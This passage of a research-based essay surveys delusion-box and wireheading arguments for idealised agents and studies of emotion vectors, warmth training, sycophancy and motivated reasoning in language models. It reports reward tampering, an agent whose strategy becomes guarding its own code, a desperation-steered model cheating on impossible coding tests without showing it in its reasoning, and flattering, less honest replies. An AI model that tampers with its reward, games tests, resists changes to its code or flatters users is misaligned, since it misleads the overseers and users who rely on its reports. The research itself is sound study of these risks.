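So far, the agent's goals have distorted how it interprets what it senses, but an agent may also be able to change what it senses. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can program. The box initially passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can make it show anything, as if the inspector could stick a photograph of a perfect wall over its camera.

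"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines which of four agents would use a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. All four are versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world that fits its observations and picks the action with the best expected result.

| Agent | What it tries to maximise | Uses the box to deceive itself? |
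|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal it receives | Yes, by setting the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Quickly receiving observations that count as reaching a goal | Yes, by producing those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, by producing a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | How much it learns about its environment | Not consistently |

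The argument for the reinforcement-learning agent is a comparison of expected rewards. Let P be its credence that the box exists, and let m be the average reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Programming the box for the maximum reward brings at least P × 1. Even if the agent would get the maximum reward whenever there was no box, ignoring the box brings at most P × m + (1 − P) × 1. The first is larger once

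P > 1 / (2 − m)

If honest work brings an average of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time its credence passes 0.67.

The goal-seeking agent uses the box at an even lower P, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. Suppose the inspector's goal is to see a green tag on every door. If honest inspection takes ten steps and the box can show the tags in one, the argument implies that the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2^(1−10), or about 0.002.

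The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because a box that always shows the same wall never surprises it, whereas a real street keeps doing so. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it learns nothing about the street from pictures it made itself, though it may still experiment with the box to learn how it works.

"Delusion" is partly the wrong word, because none of these agents has to believe anything false. The reinforcement-learning agent changes only its reward signal, so it can still see the cracks and know that it faked the reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do blind themselves, but they may still know that the box is producing what they see. They are like the students who paid to avoid a herpes test and stayed ignorant without necessarily believing they were healthy. The false belief arises later, if an engineer or another program mistakes the inspector's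 pictures for pictures of the building.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. Under some simplifying assumptions, the reinforcement-learning agent's best strategy becomes the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive with its code intact, so it has a reason to keep watching the real world for threats to its code. The prediction-seeking agent faces a dilemma, because watching for threats means seeing things it can't predict.

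Ring and Orseau present most of these results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also notes that the arguments are not complete proofs. AIXI is an idealised agent that no computer can fully run, so the results show what certain goals would favour in an agent with unlimited computing power. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained systems interfere with their own rewards.

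### Goals about the world

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard objects that this aim is very specialised and that people want agents that do many other things. For example, a knowledge-seeking inspector might learn more from a collapse than from an evacuation.

Hibbard instead defines goals over the agent's model of the world. The agent builds this model from its observations and calculates utility from it. An inspector built this way would want people out of unsafe buildings, and would use its best model to judge whether they were. It could predict that covering its camera would not help them. Covering the camera would also make its model worse and its later plans less effective, so the inspector has a reason to keep the lens clean.

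*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) takes a related approach to agents that learn their goals from reward. "Wireheading" means seizing control of one's own reward, and is named after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire. In this design, the true utility depends on the state of the world and is unknown to the agent, and the reward is only evidence about it. Suppose the inspector fixes its reward signal at 1. The signal would then read 1 whether or not the street was safe, so its likelihood ratio would be 1, and an inspector that remembered the tampering would learn nothing from it.

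These designs depend more on the agent's beliefs being accurate. Hibbard acknowledges in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that a goal defined over a model requires an accurate model, but adds that an agent without one has more basic problems. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer is in danger however its goals are defined.

The inspector can no longer satisfy its goal by doctoring its camera, but if its goals could influence how its world-model changes, it could satisfy them by coming to believe that every building was sound. A designer can reduce this risk by training the world-model only on prediction errors, as in Byrnes's picture of the brain, and by having the agent use its current model to judge any proposed change to that model. If the inspector then considered erasing its record of the cracks, its current model would predict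 that people would stay in a building that might fall.

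## Affect and motivated reasoning in language models

An engineer can prevent a planning agent's goals from influencing its world-model because the two are separate parts of the program. A language model has no such division, since its factual statements, advice and expressions of sympathy all come from one network that learned mainly by predicting text that people wrote. If part of that network works like fear or affection, nothing in the design prevents it from influencing what the model states as fact.

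There is good evidence that language models represent emotions and that these representations affect their behaviour. There is much less evidence on whether the representations also change what the models take to be true, mainly because most experiments record only what a model says.

### Finding emotions inside a model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) searched for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

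1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories (12 on each of 100 topics) in which a character felt that emotion.
3. They recorded the model's activations on each story, starting at the 50th token (a word or piece of a word), by which point the emotion should be clear. They then averaged the activations for each emotion.
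4. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about each one.
5. They removed the main patterns of variation that also appear in emotionally neutral text.

This gave them a vector for each emotion, like the fear direction that Zhou added to the building inspector. Researchers can measure how active a vector is at any point in a text, or steer the model by adding it.

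The vectors respond to meaning, not just emotional words. The "afraid" vector was active when a user wrote that someone was breaking into their flat and their phone was nearly dead. In a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, raising only the number of milligrams from a safe dose to a dangerous one changed how active the vectors were.

The same "afraid" vector responds whether the frightened party is the user, a character in a story or the assistant the model plays, so its activity doesn't mean the model itself is afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity that would amount to a mood of the assistant's own, although the model can keep track of emotions by attending to earlier text. They call what they found functional emotions and stress that these do not imply subjective experience.

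Much smaller models have similar vectors. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine open models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. A separate emotion classifier detected the intended change in 37 of 40 test cases. However, the vectors for opposite emotions, such as happiness and sadness, did not point in opposite directions. This may be partly because Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text instead of the average across emotions, so anything that all emotional texts have in common stayed in every vector.

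### Preferences and flattery

To test whether the emotion vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, then converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then selected half of the activities, added an emotion vector wherever these appeared in the text, and repeated the comparisons. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

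These effects are large. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that wins half its comparisons against an equally rated one would win 77% of them after gaining 212 points, or 15% after losing 303. But preferences can change without any change in factual beliefs. For example, the model can come to favour table formatting without changing its estimate of how long the job will take. In decision-theoretic terms, the vectors changed the model's utilities, though they may also have changed how it understood the descriptions.

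The effects on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy, are harder to classify. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but needlessly harsh. In one test, a user believed their paintings predicted the future. The unsteered model replied politely that people remember predictions that come true and forget those that don't, and suggested sealing a dated painting in front of a witness. With the "loving" vector added, it told the user they had "extraordinary intuition" and called their art "a profound gift".

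The reply alone doesn't show whether the model came to treat prophetic painting as more likely or gave a comforting answer while its estimate stayed the same. Similarly, a doctor may tell a frightened patient that everything will be fine without having changed the diagnosis.

An emotion vector can also influence a model without showing in its text. Sofroniew and colleagues set the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5% of the time when they steered it away from desperation and about 70% when they steered it towards desperation. In one transcript where desperation led it to cheat, its written reasoning contained no clear sign of emotion.

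### Testing beliefs while steering emotions

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested whether emotion vectors change the beliefs that a model expresses. They first gave copies of Qwen3-32B different beliefs about people by training each on thousands of invented articles, reports and forum threads. The documents covered the same tasks, and only the motives of the people using AI differed. A "trusting" copy read that most users wanted to help others, and a "suspicious" copy read that most wanted to exploit them. Both copies came to endorse what they had read. On multiple-choice questions, the average probability of the answers that matched a copy's documents was nearly 1 for the trusting copy and about 0.97 for the suspicious copy.

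The trusting copy also sent more money in a game where each copy started with $10 and could send some of it to a partner, who might send money back. It sent $5.74 on average, while the suspicious copy sent $4.08.

Negative emotion might have explained the difference, since documents about exploitation are grim. To test this, Kumar and colleagues built a vector that combined anger, disgust, fear and sadness and subtracted joy. They steered in both directions along this vector, by up to four times the usual gap between the two copies on it. This changed the amount sent by at most 13 cents and the endorsement of trained beliefs by at most 0.11 percentage points.

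Steering by about 80 gaps had a much larger effect. Endorsement fell to about 0.70 in the trusting copy and 0.84 in the suspicious one. Steering that strong is so far outside the models' normal range that the drop may reflect general disruption rather than anything specific to negative emotion.

An effect on a belief held with near-certainty can be hard to detect, because the credence has little room to rise. The suspicious copy's credence still had some room. A push that raises a credence from 0.50 to 0.60 multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the same push would raise a credence from 0.97 to about 0.98. That increase is roughly nine times the largest change that moderate steering produced.

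The experiment is therefore good evidence that moderate negative affect doesn't shift beliefs that training has made firm, but weaker evidence about doubtful cases. Zhou's building inspector, for example, had to interpret photographs of damage, and fear changed its descriptions of them.

Kumar and colleagues also trained copies on emotional stories about luck, in which nobody was to blame. In one story, a late frost killed every bud in a vineyard, and in its counterpart, the frost just missed. The copy trained on misfortune sent its partner $2.50, compared with $3.50 for the original model, but said it expected about as much money back as the original did. It had become less generous but not more suspicious. Each model had only one training run of this kind, so a difference of a dollar could be chance.

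### Whether warmth makes models less accurate

Developers more often change a model's manner through training than by adding vectors, and many want their models to sound warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) reported in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* that training for warmth makes models less accurate. *Nature* published the final version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), which has a more cautious title and an extra control.

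The researchers took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had made public and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then trained five models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions with checkable answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, and the original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the test. When users also stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

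To check that warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models performed about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, suspected instead that training on long, casual chats might make a model worse at short factual questions, whatever the tone. They used 15,870 conversations from the same public collection to train three smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites that followed Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests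 that both teams used.

| Model | Test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Misconceptions | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Llama | Trivia | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Llama | Medicine | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Qwen | Misconceptions | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Qwen | Trivia | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| Qwen | Medicine | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| DeepSeek | Misconceptions | 73 | 70 | 71 |
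| DeepSeek | Trivia | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| DeepSeek | Medicine | 68 | 58 | 59 |

Across these nine results, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 points with the warm ones. Someone who compared only the first and last columns would have attributed the loss to warmth, even though a similar loss occurred with the original replies.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is the mismatch between the chats and the tests, not warmth. Their own results support this, but the cold models, which were trained on the same conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models, lost little or no accuracy. If the conversations alone made the warm models less accurate, they should have done the same to the cold ones. Shi and colleagues don't discuss the cold models in their main text.

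Both studies may be right about their own models. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, which could weaken a model's earlier skills more, and their models were much smaller than the three that received cold training.

Each control also has a weakness. Cold replies are concise as well as unemotional, and learning to be concise may help with short factual questions and so offset a loss. The original replies in Shi and colleagues' control had not been rewritten, and rewriting may improve an answer as well as make it warmer. A fairer comparison would have one model rewrite every reply twice, once warmly and once in a neutral tone at the same length.

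### Questions from unhappy users

Both teams also tested what happens when the user expresses a feeling. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the warm models' disadvantage grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 points when they expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

Shi and colleagues built a larger test, EMOFACT, by adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate remark before or after each of 1,664 questions. They ran it on Llama and DeepSeek, and on new versions of both trained on 4,803 examples resembling the test questions. Some of these versions learned to be warm all the time, and others to adapt their tone to the subject.

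Emotional remarks never improved the trivia scores and lowered them by up to 5 points. Accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five of the six models. The original Llama's accuracy fell the most, from 43% to 29%, while the warm Llama's fell by only 4 points. This result doesn't fit well with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warm training makes models more vulnerable to a user's sadness, although the two studies used different training data, models and tests.

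Part of the original Llama's loss had little to do with medical knowledge. It sometimes responded to the user's distress by referring them to crisis support instead of answering the question. Similarly, other models corrected a user's false belief when asked only whether the user held it.

The feelings in these tests were the users'. Both teams measured warmth in the models' writing, not in their activations, so the results don't show whether a sad message activates something like sadness or affection in the model, or whether that causes the errors.

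### What is left of the warmth claim

It is now doubtful that warmth makes models less accurate, but there is better support for the claim that it makes them less honest. When Shi and colleagues trained three models to be warm on examples resembling the test questions, accuracy on misconceptions, trivia and medicine changed by no more than 3 points, but honesty fell in all three. The honesty test checks, among other things, whether a model's answers under pressure contradict the answers it gives when asked neutrally.

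| Model | Honesty before training | After warm training | After training with adapted tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, and this experiment had no version with a neutral tone throughout. Still, a model that keeps its knowledge but contradicts it under pressure resembles a doctor who comforts the patient without changing the diagnosis. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that most of their warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, which fits the same comparison.

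Shi and colleagues' results also do little to weaken the original finding about sycophancy. They tested models with opinion questions about politics, philosophy and AI research. The models already sided with the user at least 93% of the time before any training, so the test could hardly have detected an increase. Ibrahim and colleagues measured agreement with factual errors, and their cold models made fewer errors than their warm ones. Sofroniew and colleagues also increased sycophancy with a "loving" vector, without any training.

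Instructions can also make a model warm without training it. Shi and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o mini to be warm reduced its trivia score from 73% to 62%, though the scoring required an exact match, so a correct but chatty answer could count as wrong. The same instructions raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, possibly because they were detailed enough to help it organise its work. GPT-4o mini did best on trivia when told to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones, which suggests that a model can be both warm and accurate.

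### Whether models reason like motivated people

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models respond to the directional and accuracy goals that Kunda described in people. It repeated four studies of political opinion, originally run with 8,558 people, on ten models from five companies.

In one of the studies, people read about a US energy law and said how strongly they supported it. Some thought they would have to justify their party affiliation later, which gave them a reason to side with their party. Others thought they would have to justify their opinion of the law, which gave them a reason to be accurate. The first group moved towards their party's position. Other studies varied how divided the parties seemed, or presented science as a political dispute.

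Pate and colleagues gave the models the same texts and compared the results using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of results rank the experimental conditions in the same order, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. The models answered reliably enough for 22 of the 40 possible comparisons. Tau ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, and only three values were statistically significant. The models also matched people's ratings of argument strength poorly.

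This shows that models without an assigned identity are poor substitutes for people in such studies. It doesn't show that models are free of motivated reasoning, because a model with no assigned identity may have no motive, unlike a person who expects to defend their party affiliation. The experiment also used small or older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so stronger models may respond differently.

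Researchers can give a model the side it lacks by assigning it a persona. Pate and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Dash and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues, that gave models traits such as a political affiliation, a gender or an occupation. The models' answers then became biased in ways that resemble human motivated reasoning. But a model told that it is a committed partisan may only be predicting what one would say. In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments, models that had learned to play a character usually gave up the character's false beliefs under mild pressure. A biased answer from a persona is therefore weak evidence that the model has accepted the conclusion.

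A motive can also come from training. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that rewarding a model for reaching a particular conclusion can bias its stated reasoning towards that conclusion.

### What a model represents as true

Almost all of this evidence comes from models' outputs. Kumar and colleagues, for example, measured a model's beliefs under emotion steering as the probabilities it gave to different answers. Truth probes, such as the one Sturgeon and colleagues used on role-playing models, rely on a model's activations instead.

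Kumar and colleagues built such a probe from simple statements about cities and Spanish translations, then applied it to claims about why people use AI. Each copy represented the claims from its own training documents as truer than the competing ones, and the pattern held when the researchers negated the claims. So the training had changed the copies' internal representations as well as their wording.

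They also applied the probe to the copies trained on stories of good and bad luck. It scored the claims as somewhat truer in both copies than in the original model, but ranked them in the same order. Training on gloomy stories did not make exploitation seem especially common, nor did happy stories have that effect for kindness. This is the only experiment described here that combines emotional material with an internal measure of truth, but it tests affect indirectly, because a model trained on sad stories need not have any sadness active when it judges a claim.

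Kumar and colleagues did not use the probe while steering emotions. A direct test would add fear to a model's activations and see whether the probe's reading for "the building is unsafe" rises. But the reading could rise for an uninteresting reason. If the probe reads the same activations that the researchers steer, then

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

Here h is the activations, v the fear vector, α the steering strength and w the direction that the probe reads as truth. The last term is the same for every statement, so if the fear and truth directions overlap at all, adding the fear vector shifts every reading by the same amount, even if the model's view of the building hasn't changed.

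Researchers could control for this by also testing the opposite statement, "the building is safe". An automatic shift would move both readings in the same direction by the same amount. If fear had changed what the model takes to be true, the reading for "unsafe" should rise relative to the reading for "safe".
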